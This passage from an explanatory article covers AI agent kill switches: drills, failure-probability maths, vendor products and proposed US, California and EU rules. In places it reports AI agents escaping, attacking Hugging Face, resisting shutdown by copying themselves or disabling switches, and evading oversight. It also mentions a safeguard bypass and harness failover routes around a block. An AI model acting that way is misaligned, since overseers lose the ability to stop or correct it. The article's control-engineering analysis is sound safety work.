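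The EU trading rule requires a designated staff member to turn a system back on after it reaches its execution limit. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management team has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorize it. The exception may cover only that trade. The refund company could similarly require one approval from the team that runs the agent and another from someone outside that team. An automatic trigger should never lift its own stop just because the measurement has returned to normal, since the share of approved claims falls to zero once refunds stop, whether or not anyone has corrected the policy.

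OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the September incident. According to Kahn, it will resume only after confirming that the gap is closed and having people attack the system again to look for other gaps. It had already paused for two weeks in late July to improve its security after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and another agent still escaped in September. Fixing the known fault may therefore not be enough. The refund company should correct its policy, run the agent on old complaints without paying anything, and then move it from "read-only" to "approval required" and finally to "run".

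But if resuming is too difficult, operators may hesitate to stop the agent. If a rule raised four false alarms a month and each one required a full investigation, somebody would soon raise the threshold or turn the rule off. The company could let one person lift an automatic pause after a short checklist, and require two people and a test whenever it has found a real fault or stopped the whole fleet.

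## How a kill switch is tested and kept working

The refund company's gateway reads the switch before every payment, but the switch is almost always set to "run", so the code that refuses a payment may not execute for months. If that code breaks in the meantime, nobody notices until the next stop order.

### Why a kill switch decays

In *AI Agent Kill Switches*, Kelly of Waxell, a vendor of agent controls, describes changes that can break a kill switch without any visible error. If engineers change how an agent renews its access tokens, the call that should revoke them may start returning an error code that nobody reads. If an upgrade to the agent framework changes how it registers sub-agents, the stop order may no longer reach them. Kelly compares such a switch to a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

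A switch can also become slower. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* attributes this to small, sensible changes by different teams, such as the platform team adding a content network to reduce the load on the flag service. In its example, a stop took 12 seconds one quarter and 47 the next. For the refund agent, the extra 35 seconds would cost $14,000 per stop order.

Kelly recommends stop mechanisms that run during normal operation, such as heartbeats. If a heartbeat fails, the agent stops and somebody notices. That is a good reason to use leases, but normal operation tests only their renewal. The code that pauses a worker runs only when its lease expires, so an update could break that code without anyone noticing. False alarms from an automatic rule help more, because each one actually triggers the switch and staff can check whether refunds stopped, but they don't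 test the login and dashboard that an operator would use.

Few organizations seem to test their shutdown processes. In 2026, the professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and security. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down AI systems and tested it regularly, and that 56% did not know how long a shutdown would take. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* reports that 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. Some respondents may not work with AI systems, so the figures may understate how many organizations are prepared.

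### The chance that the switch fails when needed

Engineers in the process industries have the same problem with shutdown valves, which may stay open for years and then have to close once. They calculate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety device doesn't work at the moment somebody needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it as follows. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the device is broken at time *t* after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt). The average over the interval T between two tests is:

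```
(1/T) × ∫ from 0 to T of (1 − e^(−λt)) dt  =  1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)  ≈  λT/2
```

The intuition behind the approximation is that about λT failures occur per interval, each on average halfway through, leaving the device broken for the remaining half.

Suppose the refund company's switch breaks silently once every two years, so λ is 0.5 per year. If a stop order fails, the company has to redeploy the agent instead, which takes 10 minutes and costs $240,000.

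| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact value | Average loss per stop order from a broken switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 0.21 | $51,000 |
| Three months | 0.06 | 0.06 | $14,000 |
| One week | 0.005 | 0.005 | $1,200 |

With yearly tests, about one stop order in five would fail. The approximation is too high in that row because a switch that is already broken can't break again.

The rate of one break every two years is only an illustration, but the company can estimate its own rate from its test records. If 3 of 20 quarterly tests over five years found a fault, the rate is about 0.6 a year. Hardware can fail much less often. Lundteigen and Rausand's example component has a hidden failure about once in 56 years, so with yearly tests it is broken less than 1% of the time.

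The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures occur at a constant rate.
- Faults in the switch have nothing to do with the incidents that require it.
- Every test finds every fault and causes no new ones.
- After a test and any repair, the switch is as good as new.

A constant rate suits software poorly because software usually breaks when somebody changes something, so the company should also test the switch after changes. NASA advises its engineers to rerun every test of a safety requirement when a change affects that requirement, and it lists updates to libraries and third-party components among the events that call for retesting. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), from the software security foundation OWASP, covers AI systems that attack networks to find security holes. It requires a kill switch, and it similarly requires new tests of the safety controls after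 platform updates. Regular tests are still necessary because a flag vendor or payment provider may change something without telling the company.

A fault in the switch, like an outage of its database, can have the same cause as an incident, so the chance that the switch fails during an incident may be higher than the formula gives.

### Tests that miss some faults

The most important assumption is that a test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this "overly optimistic" for many applications, because a realistic test of an industrial plant is often impractical or even dangerous. Coverage is the share of hidden faults that a test finds, so a test with a coverage of 0.7 finds 70% of them (Merten, 2025, in *Safety*).

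Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add coverage to the formula. If a frequent test with coverage C takes place at intervals of T, and a full test at longer intervals of F finds everything else, the chance of failure is about:

```
C × λT/2  +  (1 − C) × λF/2
```

Suppose the refund company runs a quick test every week that finds 70% of faults and a full test once a year. The chance of failure is about 0.08, made up of 0.003 from faults the quick test can find and 0.075 from faults only the full test can find. That is 16 times the chance with a weekly test that finds every fault. Running the quick test every day would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from faults it can't find. Running the full test every quarter would reduce the chance to about 0.02.

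A second way to stop the refunds, such as canceling the agent's key with the payment provider, also helps. Lundteigen and Rausand give the chance that two independent devices are both broken as (λT)²/3, where λ is each device's failure rate and T is the time between tests. If each breaks once every two years and the company tests both quarterly, the chance is 0.005, compared with 0.06 for one device. But a single fault can disable both, such as the failure of a login service that operators need for either one. If a tenth of all breaks affected both, the chance would rise to about 0.01, mostly because of shared faults.

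### A drill, step by step

A drill is a planned throw of the switch to see whether and how fast actions stop. For the refund company, it could go as follows:

1. List every path by which the agent can pay a customer, and write down the stop latency allowed for each.
2. Start harmless test actions on every path, such as one-cent refunds to a card that the company owns. Number them and send several a second. Put some in queues and delegate some to other agents.
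3. Check with the payment provider that the test refunds arrive. Otherwise a broken test program would look like a successful stop.
4. Throw the switch the way the person on duty would do it at night, starting with the login, and record the time of the stop order.
5. Record the last action that takes effect on each path, using the provider's records rather than the workers' own logs.
6. Check the queues, the delegated work and the scheduled jobs. Keep watching for longer than the longest retry delay or token lifetime.
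7. Restore the switch. New test refunds should go out, while refunds that the agent decided on before the stop order should stay blocked.
8. Compare each path with its allowed stop latency and with the last drill.

The results might look like this:

| Path | Last test action after the stop order | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | 0.4 seconds | 2 seconds | Passed |
| Store credit | 0.6 seconds | 2 seconds | Passed |
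| Queue of failed payments | 15 minutes | 2 seconds | Failed |
| Nightly transfers | None so far | 2 seconds | Unknown until the job has run |

In this example, the queue retries payments every 15 minutes without going through the gateway. An operator who watched only the refund tool, or watched the queue for only a minute, would have missed these retries. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers testing agents in closed environments, warns that stopping an agent could even trigger new activity.

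Differences between clocks can distort measurements of such short times. If the provider's clock is half a second behind the operator's, a refund that arrives 0.4 seconds after the stop order appears to have arrived before it. One solution is to have the same program send the stop order and the numbered test refunds, so the company can count how many refunds sent after the order still went through.

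OWASP's *Implementation Guide* gives an example target in which penetration-testing agents start no new actions more than 5 seconds after a stop command, and the system ends everything by force after 60 seconds. The guide recommends testing the switch in drills and lists having no way to verify that a stop worked as a common mistake.

A basic drill takes place while everything else works normally. These tests add complications:

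| Test | What the company does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost store | Cuts the gateway's connection to the switch's database, then gives a stop order | Refunds end when the grace period does, and stay blocked after the connection returns |
| Restarted worker | Stops refunds, restarts one worker and starts a new one | Neither worker pays |
| Parallel action | Requests a refund and an e-mail in one reply, and gives the stop order after their approval but before either takes effect | Neither takes effect |
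| Newly added tool | Adds a harmless payment tool in the usual way, without preparing it for the drill | The switch blocks the tool |

For the parallel test, the company should replace the model with a short script, because a real model might request one action at a time during the drill and both at once during an incident. To help test new tools, the company can use OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, which lets teams turn known ways of abusing an agent into automatic tests and rerun them whenever the models, tools or connections change. The company could also block any release in which a tool has no stop test.

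### What counts as proof of a stop

After a drill or a real stop order, a dashboard may show "stopped" when the system has only sent the order. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) sets out what a company would have to record to justify showing "stopped". The paper is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Abak, an independent researcher and its sole author, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027, and the only implementations it lists are Abak's own, all of them partial.

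Abak treats the steps of a stop as separate facts, because evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For the refund company, they come down to five:

- **Decided:** a person or a rule decided to stop refunds.
- **Sent:** the order left the system that issued it.
- **Received:** the enforcement point read this exact order. A message queue's reply that it has accepted the order does not count.
- **Applied:** the enforcement point reports that it is now refusing refunds.
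- **Observed:** somebody checked that no further refunds took effect.

The company needs these records for each target, meaning each enforcement point that has to act on the order. Abak's example has two targets. At the refund company, these might be the payment gateway and the service that issues store credit. If the gateway confirms that it has received and applied the order but the store-credit service sends nothing back, the stop is unconfirmed. Similarly, if each of the 20 workers has its own check and 19 confirm the order, the last one may still be paying $20 a second.

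Two of Abak's rules prevent a report from looking better than it should. First, the company has to set the list of targets before it looks at the replies. Otherwise a target that never answered might drop off the list, and the report would show 19 confirmations out of 19 instead of 19 out of 20. Second, a missing reply counts as "unconfirmed" rather than "failed", because the order may have arrived and only the reply got lost. The company should treat that agent as still running, as with Zhu and Wang's verdict "unknown".

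An independent observer has to confirm the last fact, because an enforcement point that reports "applied" is only describing its own work. Under Abak, a second program does not count as independent just because it has a different name or key. *Safe AI Evaluation* suggests a similar check for a control that cuts an agent off from the internet. A separate verifier reads an independently collected record of network traffic, which neither the agent nor the control can change, to see whether the control blocked a test connection. For refunds, the payment provider's list of transactions can serve as that record.

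*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to whole agents. It rates releases from 0 to 7, with a maximum of 2 unless someone has shown the release's safety behavior in actual runs. Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agent projects from code and documentation alone. Of the 18 that received a rating, 17 scored 1 and one scored 2. The low scores are partly a result of the rule and don't show that the agents were unsafe, and the scale still needs validation. The rule makes sense for kill switches, though, because documentation can describe a switch that no longer works.

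### Drills and formal proofs

Each drill tests the real installation, including its passwords, caches and staff, but only on one occasion. If quarterly drills succeed 20 times in a row over five years, the switch's true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, even if nothing about the switch changed in that time. Ruling out a fault that appears in one stop out of a thousand would take about 3,000 successful drills.

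Drills can easily miss an error that occurs only when a stop order arrives within a certain millisecond. A formal proof can rule out such an error because it covers every case within a precise description of the program. The checks on SoundGate, for example, exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. The company can also repeat the stop thousands of times in a test environment, which makes rare faults more likely to appear but doesn't prove that none remain.

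A proof can't show that the installed system matches the description used in the proof. For example, a proof that the gateway refuses every request after a stop order would still hold if a worker paid a refund with an old password, because that request would never reach the gateway. To conclude that refunds stop, the company also has to establish that every refund goes through the gateway. The proof in the Unfireable Safety Kernel has the same limit.

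Drills have a related weakness, because they test only the paths on the company's list. Abak therefore distinguishes between getting replies from every listed target and having evidence that the list is complete. Comparing the provider's payments with the gateway's log can reveal paths missing from the list.

A proof is most worthwhile for the small piece of code that decides whether an action may run, since many actions depend on it and it rarely changes. For most companies, a first full drill is probably more urgent, because an afternoon's drill can reveal a forgotten queue or an expired login.

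### Testing in production

A fault may exist only in the live system, because a test environment has its own passwords, caches and traffic. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* therefore recommends throwing the switch in live operation as well as in the test environment, at a quiet time, and suggests doing so every quarter. It acknowledges that most teams avoid this drill because it could cause an incident. Their fear is justified, since a kill switch set off Cloudflare's outage in December 2025.

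A live drill carries little risk for the refund company. Stopping all refunds for 2 minutes delays at most 1,200 of them, which customers would hardly notice. The company can reduce the risk further by having a second person ready to restore service and by not holding the drill during a release. If an agent monitors patients, staff would have to take over the monitoring before the drill starts.

Where a full stop is too risky or expensive to repeat often, partial tests can be run between full ones. Rausand and Lundteigen describe how plants check whether a shutdown valve is stuck by closing it only 15% or 20% of the way, which does not stop production. The refund company could similarly create a test customer and stop only that customer's refunds every week. The stop order would pass through the real dashboard, database and gateway while real customers still received their refunds. This would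 not test the setting that stops all refunds, so the quarterly full drill is still necessary.

If a drill fails, the company should pause the refunds until it has repaired the switch. Running without protection during a repair can be a greater risk than all the undetected faults together. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a system with two redundant parts is tested every year, and each repair takes a month. If the plant keeps running with both parts disconnected during repairs, the repairs contribute 57 times as much to the chance of failure as undetected faults do.

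### Who owns the stop-latency target

A stop order usually passes through several teams' systems, and the switch can get slower even while each team meets its own goals. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* recommends making one team, usually the one that owns the agent, responsible for the total stop latency. That team needs authority to veto other teams' changes, such as a longer polling interval, and should keep a list of every system on the path with its measured delay.

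The agent's team is a good choice because the target depends on how fast the agent can do harm, and the team is the first to know when that changes. If the refund company is willing to lose $2,000 after a stop order and loses $400 a second, it can allow 5 seconds. If it doubles the number of workers, it would lose $4,000 in 5 seconds, so the target has to fall to 2.5 seconds.

But the same team has an interest in a good result, so it might schedule the drill for a convenient moment or leave out an awkward path. Another team, such as security or internal audit, should therefore run the drill and judge the evidence.

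The measured time also belongs in the instructions for the person on duty. They might read: "Refunds should stop within 2 seconds. If any go out after 5 seconds, cancel the agent's key with the payment provider."

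## What AI companies offer and what laws ask for

The refund company could build its kill switch itself, but many companies will buy at least part of theirs. Products sold under that name work quite differently, and a buyer can compare them with five questions:

- What does the switch block?
- Does the software check it before each action?
- How old can the value behind a check be?
- What happens to work already under way?
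- What happens if the service that holds the switch is down?

### Switches that stop new credentials

Okta sells software that manages logins and access rights for AI agents as well as people. To use the kill switch in Okta for AI Agents, an administrator manually deactivates the agent's record, its linked application, and the authorization server that issues its access tokens. After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens, but Okta warns that existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately.

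The check therefore happens when the agent requests a token, not before each action. Each token works like a lease. If the refund company's tokens lasted an hour, the 20 workers could pay up to 36,000 more refunds, worth $1.44 million, after an administrator had completed all three steps. With 5-minute tokens, they could pay up to 3,000, worth $120,000.

Revoking the tokens closes this gap only if the revocation reaches the services that accept them. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they would accept a revoked token until it expired. To prevent this, the company would have to make its payment gateway check each token with Okta, which amounts to a live read.

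If several agents get their tokens from the same authorization server, deactivating that server stops all of them, so an agent that may need to be stopped separately should have its own.

As of June 2026, Okta's switch did not trigger automatically, even after a policy violation or unusual behavior. Okta advised customers who needed a fast response to set up alerts in their security monitoring and keep written instructions for staff. Automatic triggers were on its product roadmap.

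### Rules checked at each step

Agent Control, an open-source program built by the company Galileo, comes closer to a check before each action. It works with Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. Operators keep rules on a central server and can add, edit or disable them without changing the agent's code. Agents fetch their rules while running and apply them at every relevant step.

Each rule has four parts. An operator could combine them into a kill switch for refunds like this:

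| Part of the rule | What it determines | Setting for a refund stop |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the check runs | Before a tool runs |
| Selector | What the check inspects | The name of the tool |
| Evaluator | How it decides whether the rule matches | A list that contains the refund tool |
| Action | What happens on a match | Deny |

When a "deny" rule matches, the software raises an error and blocks the step. An operator could prepare such a rule in advance, leave it disabled, and enable it to stop refunds.

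Strands Agents demonstrates the rules with an agent that e-mails monthly account summaries to bank customers. The agent's first draft contains a full account number and an exact balance. A "steer" rule sends the model an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amounts, and the model revises the draft accordingly. Two "deny" rules then check the e-mail tool's input for passwords and internal data before the e-mail goes out. Steering works only if the model follows the instruction, so a kill switch should use "deny".

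The refund rule blocks refunds only when it matches, so a worker that never received the rule would keep issuing them. The demonstration doesn't show this weakness. Similarly, a switch that blocks only on "stop" lets actions through when its value is missing.

It is also unclear how quickly a running agent receives a new rule. The sample program fetches the agent's rules at startup. One sample rule is set to run on the server, which suggests that the agent makes a network request at each step and so gets a fairly current value. But Strands Agents doesn't specify a refresh interval for rules or what an agent does if the server is unreachable. The refund company could test both in a drill by enabling the rule while a worker is running, then repeating the test with the server disconnected.

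Agent Control is a hook that runs as a plugin inside the agent's program, so code in that program could remove it. For cases where steering isn't enough, Strands Agents suggests adding a "hard guardrail", AgentCore Policy, a separate Amazon product that enforces rules at a gateway in front of the tools. That gateway seems the better place for a payment agent's main switch.

### Switches that cut off the model

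The security company CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. According to CrowdStrike's *Secure your AI*, the switch cuts off access to chosen AI models and their providers at a central gateway. The company lists stops for a particular type of agent as "coming soon". CrowdStrike (2026) presents the switch as a foundation for containing agents across its products, which suggests that containment of individual agents is not yet available.

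This switch cuts off the agent's access to its model, so a refund worker can still run a tool call it has already received. If each reply contains one refund, at most 20 more refunds go out. That is as good as a live read before each payment if the gateway has the current value.

The limit no longer holds if a reply contains several refunds, or if the model has started a script that pays refunds in a loop. Queued payments can also go out without the model. Some harnesses could get around the block because they switch to a second provider when the first one fails. If the operator has blocked only the first, the harness would treat the stop order as an outage and continue with the other model. A worker with its own key to the provider could also bypass the gateway.

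Blocking a model to stop refunds also prevents the agent from answering questions about deliveries, and it stops every other agent in the company that uses the same model. Stopping agents by type would keep the other agents running, but this agent still couldn't answer delivery questions.

In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the gateway was in "pre-beta", with general release planned for the following quarter. CrowdStrike describes it as a central control point for a company's AI traffic, including the MCP traffic between agents and tools. If it can refuse individual tool calls, customers could use it to block refunds without cutting off access to the model.

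CrowdStrike also lets administrators list the agents that may run on a company's computers, and blocks all others. A buyer should ask whether removing an agent from this list stops copies that are already running. Anthropic's minimum-version setting for Claude Code does not stop running copies.

Okta and Strands Agents give these answers to the five questions:

| Question | Okta for AI Agents | Agent Control with Strands Agents |
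|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | New access tokens | Any step that matches a "deny" rule |
| Checked before each action | No, only when the agent requests a token | Yes, if a rule covers the action |
| Age of the value | Up to the lifetime of a token | Not stated |
| Work under way | Continues on existing tokens | Not stated |
| Control service down | Not stated | Not stated |

Some of the missing answers can be inferred from the design. If Okta's service were down, an agent would stop when its tokens expired because it couldn't renew them, but an administrator couldn't stop it sooner.

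### When a model maker stops everyone

The companies that make the models can stop far more agents than any customer can. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on the models that restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned.

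The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass let the model find security holes in software and show how to exploit them.

A narrow order became a complete stop because requests to the models lacked the label that the order depended on.

The episode also matters to companies that only deploy agents. If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model because of a fault unrelated to refunds, and the company deploying it could not have reversed the decision.

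OpenAI's and Microsoft's agent frameworks have functions for cancelling a single run, but Khan's tests showed that these don't reliably stop an action already under way.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US lawmakers want the makers of the most powerful models to be able to stop them, and the government to be able to order them to do so. The main proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The details below come from the July 13 draft that Lieu's office published.

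The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company has duties under it only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

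Companies that build agents on somebody else's model are therefore not exempt as such, but few would meet all three conditions:

| Company | Operates the technology | Offers it to others | $500 million in revenue from it | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software firm with $600 million in sales of agents built on that model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
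| The refund company | Yes | No, it uses the agent for its own refunds | No | No |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, and would have to update them every year. It could also change which companies and systems the rules cover. In doing so, it would have to consider the costs for small businesses and how developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The method of release matters because a developer can't stop a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

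Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

Lieu's office says the bill would also require the ability to throttle a system, or slow it down. The draft only requires DHS to consider throttling, among several measures, when it writes the rules. The others include disabling a single capability and moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. That last measure could be the most useful for a company that deploys agents, because its agents could keep working.

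### How a federal stop order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after one of these incidents, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the economic damage reached $100 million
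- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The order would then go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
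2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. DHS verifies this through an audit, technical data, an inspection or another investigation.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for violating the bill in general and $20 million a day for violating its provisions on emergency orders.

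For the mechanism, step 4 is the bill's best feature because it requires someone outside the company to check whether the system really stopped, in addition to the company's own confirmation. Abak's draft standard also requires an independent observer.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no time limit for stopping a system, and it doesn't require companies to set their own target or measure how long a stop takes. Its phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving, notifying and confirming, and could mean seconds or days. A single limit for every system would be hard to justify, because the tolerable delay depends on how fast a system can do harm. Within 180 days, DHS would publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could address how fast a stop should be.

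The bill also does not require drills, so a company could comply with a switch that nobody had used since installation. The bill would not count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that finds a broken switch in a drill and repairs it. A company that never runs drills would get the same 30 days, even if it first discovered the defect during an incident.

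The draft bill does not require the switch to be out of the AI system's reach. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that capable models can resist being turned off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models attempting all three. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident that can lead to a federal order. But if the system has disabled the switch, the company may be unable to carry out that order.

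Even a working switch of the required kind would stop the model but not the payments an agent had already queued. The cost of the refund company's wrong refunds would also be unlikely to bring them to the government's attention, because at $400 a second the agent would need almost three days to cause $100 million in damage.

### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names two incidents that the bill is meant to address: the attack on Hugging Face by an agent that used OpenAI's models, and the discovery about Anthropic's models. In the office's view, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to respond to the discovery. The draft's text makes it doubtful that a federal stop order would have been available in either case.

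The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model and began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. DHS might argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agent broke into another company's computers, since the bill describes one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment. But the wording leaves room for a dispute, which would take time to resolve.

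In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. That was a reason for concern, but Roll Call does not report that anyone was hurt or that the model escaped control or resisted a shutdown. The Secretary could give an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The draft mentions credible risk only among the matters DHS would have to consider for its rules, not in the emergency power.

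Lawmakers could fix both problems by covering tests that affect outside systems and by defining when a risk is serious enough for an order. The second change would also give the government more power.

In late November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Other recent attempts to require AI kill switches include Senate bill 5417 and a House bill by Representative Kean, according to Feldgoise and colleagues.

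### California's order and recommendations

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to build in a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he revived the idea in September 2026, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

The executive order of September 18 directed a state agency to gather experts, who had two months to recommend changes to the law. The order itself doesn't require any company to have a kill switch. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the proposals for the experts to consider included a switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent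 organization.

That goes further than the federal bill, which provides for verification only after an emergency order. Because switches can stop working without anyone noticing, repeated checks are more useful than one inspection after an incident, as long as the verifier triggers the switch rather than just reading the company's description of it.

The experts' recommendations followed on November 18. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).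 Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down.

The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days the federal bill would allow. A government can hardly order a timely stop if it learns of an incident two weeks later. Even in 48 hours, the refund agent would pay 1.7 million refunds, totaling $69 million.

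Verification is less reliable when the verifier isn't independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The recommendations therefore include state licenses for auditors, and the experts suggest the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose.

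None of this is law yet. California's legislators can propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could limit parts of the plan. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevents states from going beyond federal standards.

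### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Whether the EU rule applies depends on what a system is used for, not on what its model cost. A bank that builds a lending agent on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name would have to provide the stop procedure, even if it earned nothing from selling AI. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

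Reaching a "safe state" resembles a category 1 stop in machine safety. For a lending agent, it could mean leaving no loan half approved. Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't require drills of the stop procedure. The original Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

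| Text | Time limit for the stop | Checks that the stop works | Does it reach a company that builds an agent on another's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None in figures | By DHS, after an emergency order | Only if it offers the technology to others and earns $500 million from it |
| California's recommendations (not yet a bill) | Depends on the legislation | Verification of shutdown procedures | Depends on the legislation, but the shutdown proposals focus on developers of large systems |
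| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None in figures | No drills of the stop | Yes, for high-risk uses |

Securities law is more specific, since the EU's trading rule demands an immediate stop from the firm that runs the algorithm, whoever wrote it.

### Who should be able to order a stop

Supporters of the federal bill argue that companies have no general duty to keep a working off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down when they malfunction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets, just as brakes let cars go fast.

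Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The result doesn't show that voters also want the government to be able to trigger a shutdown, which is more disputed.

In October 2026, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier objected in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it remains unclear what lawmakers' kill switches would shut off, who would decide, and when a stop would be justified. Under the federal bill, one cabinet secretary would decide, without first going to court. The Secretary must consult two officials but doesn't need their agreement. That allows a fast decision, but a mistaken order could stay in force for a week while the company waits for an answer to its appeal.

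The bill is less clear about when a stop is justified. An incident involving unintended harm qualifies only if the harm reaches 10 deaths or $100 million, but a loss-of-control scenario has no minimum. Read literally, that category might include an agent that deletes its user's e-mail against orders, if the agent runs on a covered model. The order would have to be proportionate, so one that shut down the whole model over a single inbox should be overturned if challenged. A narrower definition of loss of control would still make it clearer to companies and officials when a stop is allowed.

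The hardest question is what a stop would shut off, because thousands of companies can depend on one model. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions can cause more collateral damage. They recommend that whoever orders a stop first establish where the incident comes from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Officials would need the company's help with most of this. The federal bill would require DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the provision on emergency orders doesn't repeat that requirement.

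Finding these answers takes time. If officials needed a day before they could order a stop, an agent as fast as the refund agent would carry out 864,000 more actions. A government power is therefore best suited to cases where a company can't or won't stop its own system. California's proposal, as Lost Coast Outpost describes it, is limited to companies that refuse to act. The federal bill would let the Secretary give an order even if the company was already dealing with the incident.

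Companies that deploy agents have little say in either case. Under the federal bill, only the company that receives the order can ask DHS to reconsider it. Its customers would get a notice where practicable, but their agents might lose access to the model before the customers had read the notice. The refund company can prepare by cutting off the model in a drill and checking that its workers record the refunds they have paid, start no new ones, and pass waiting customers to human staff.
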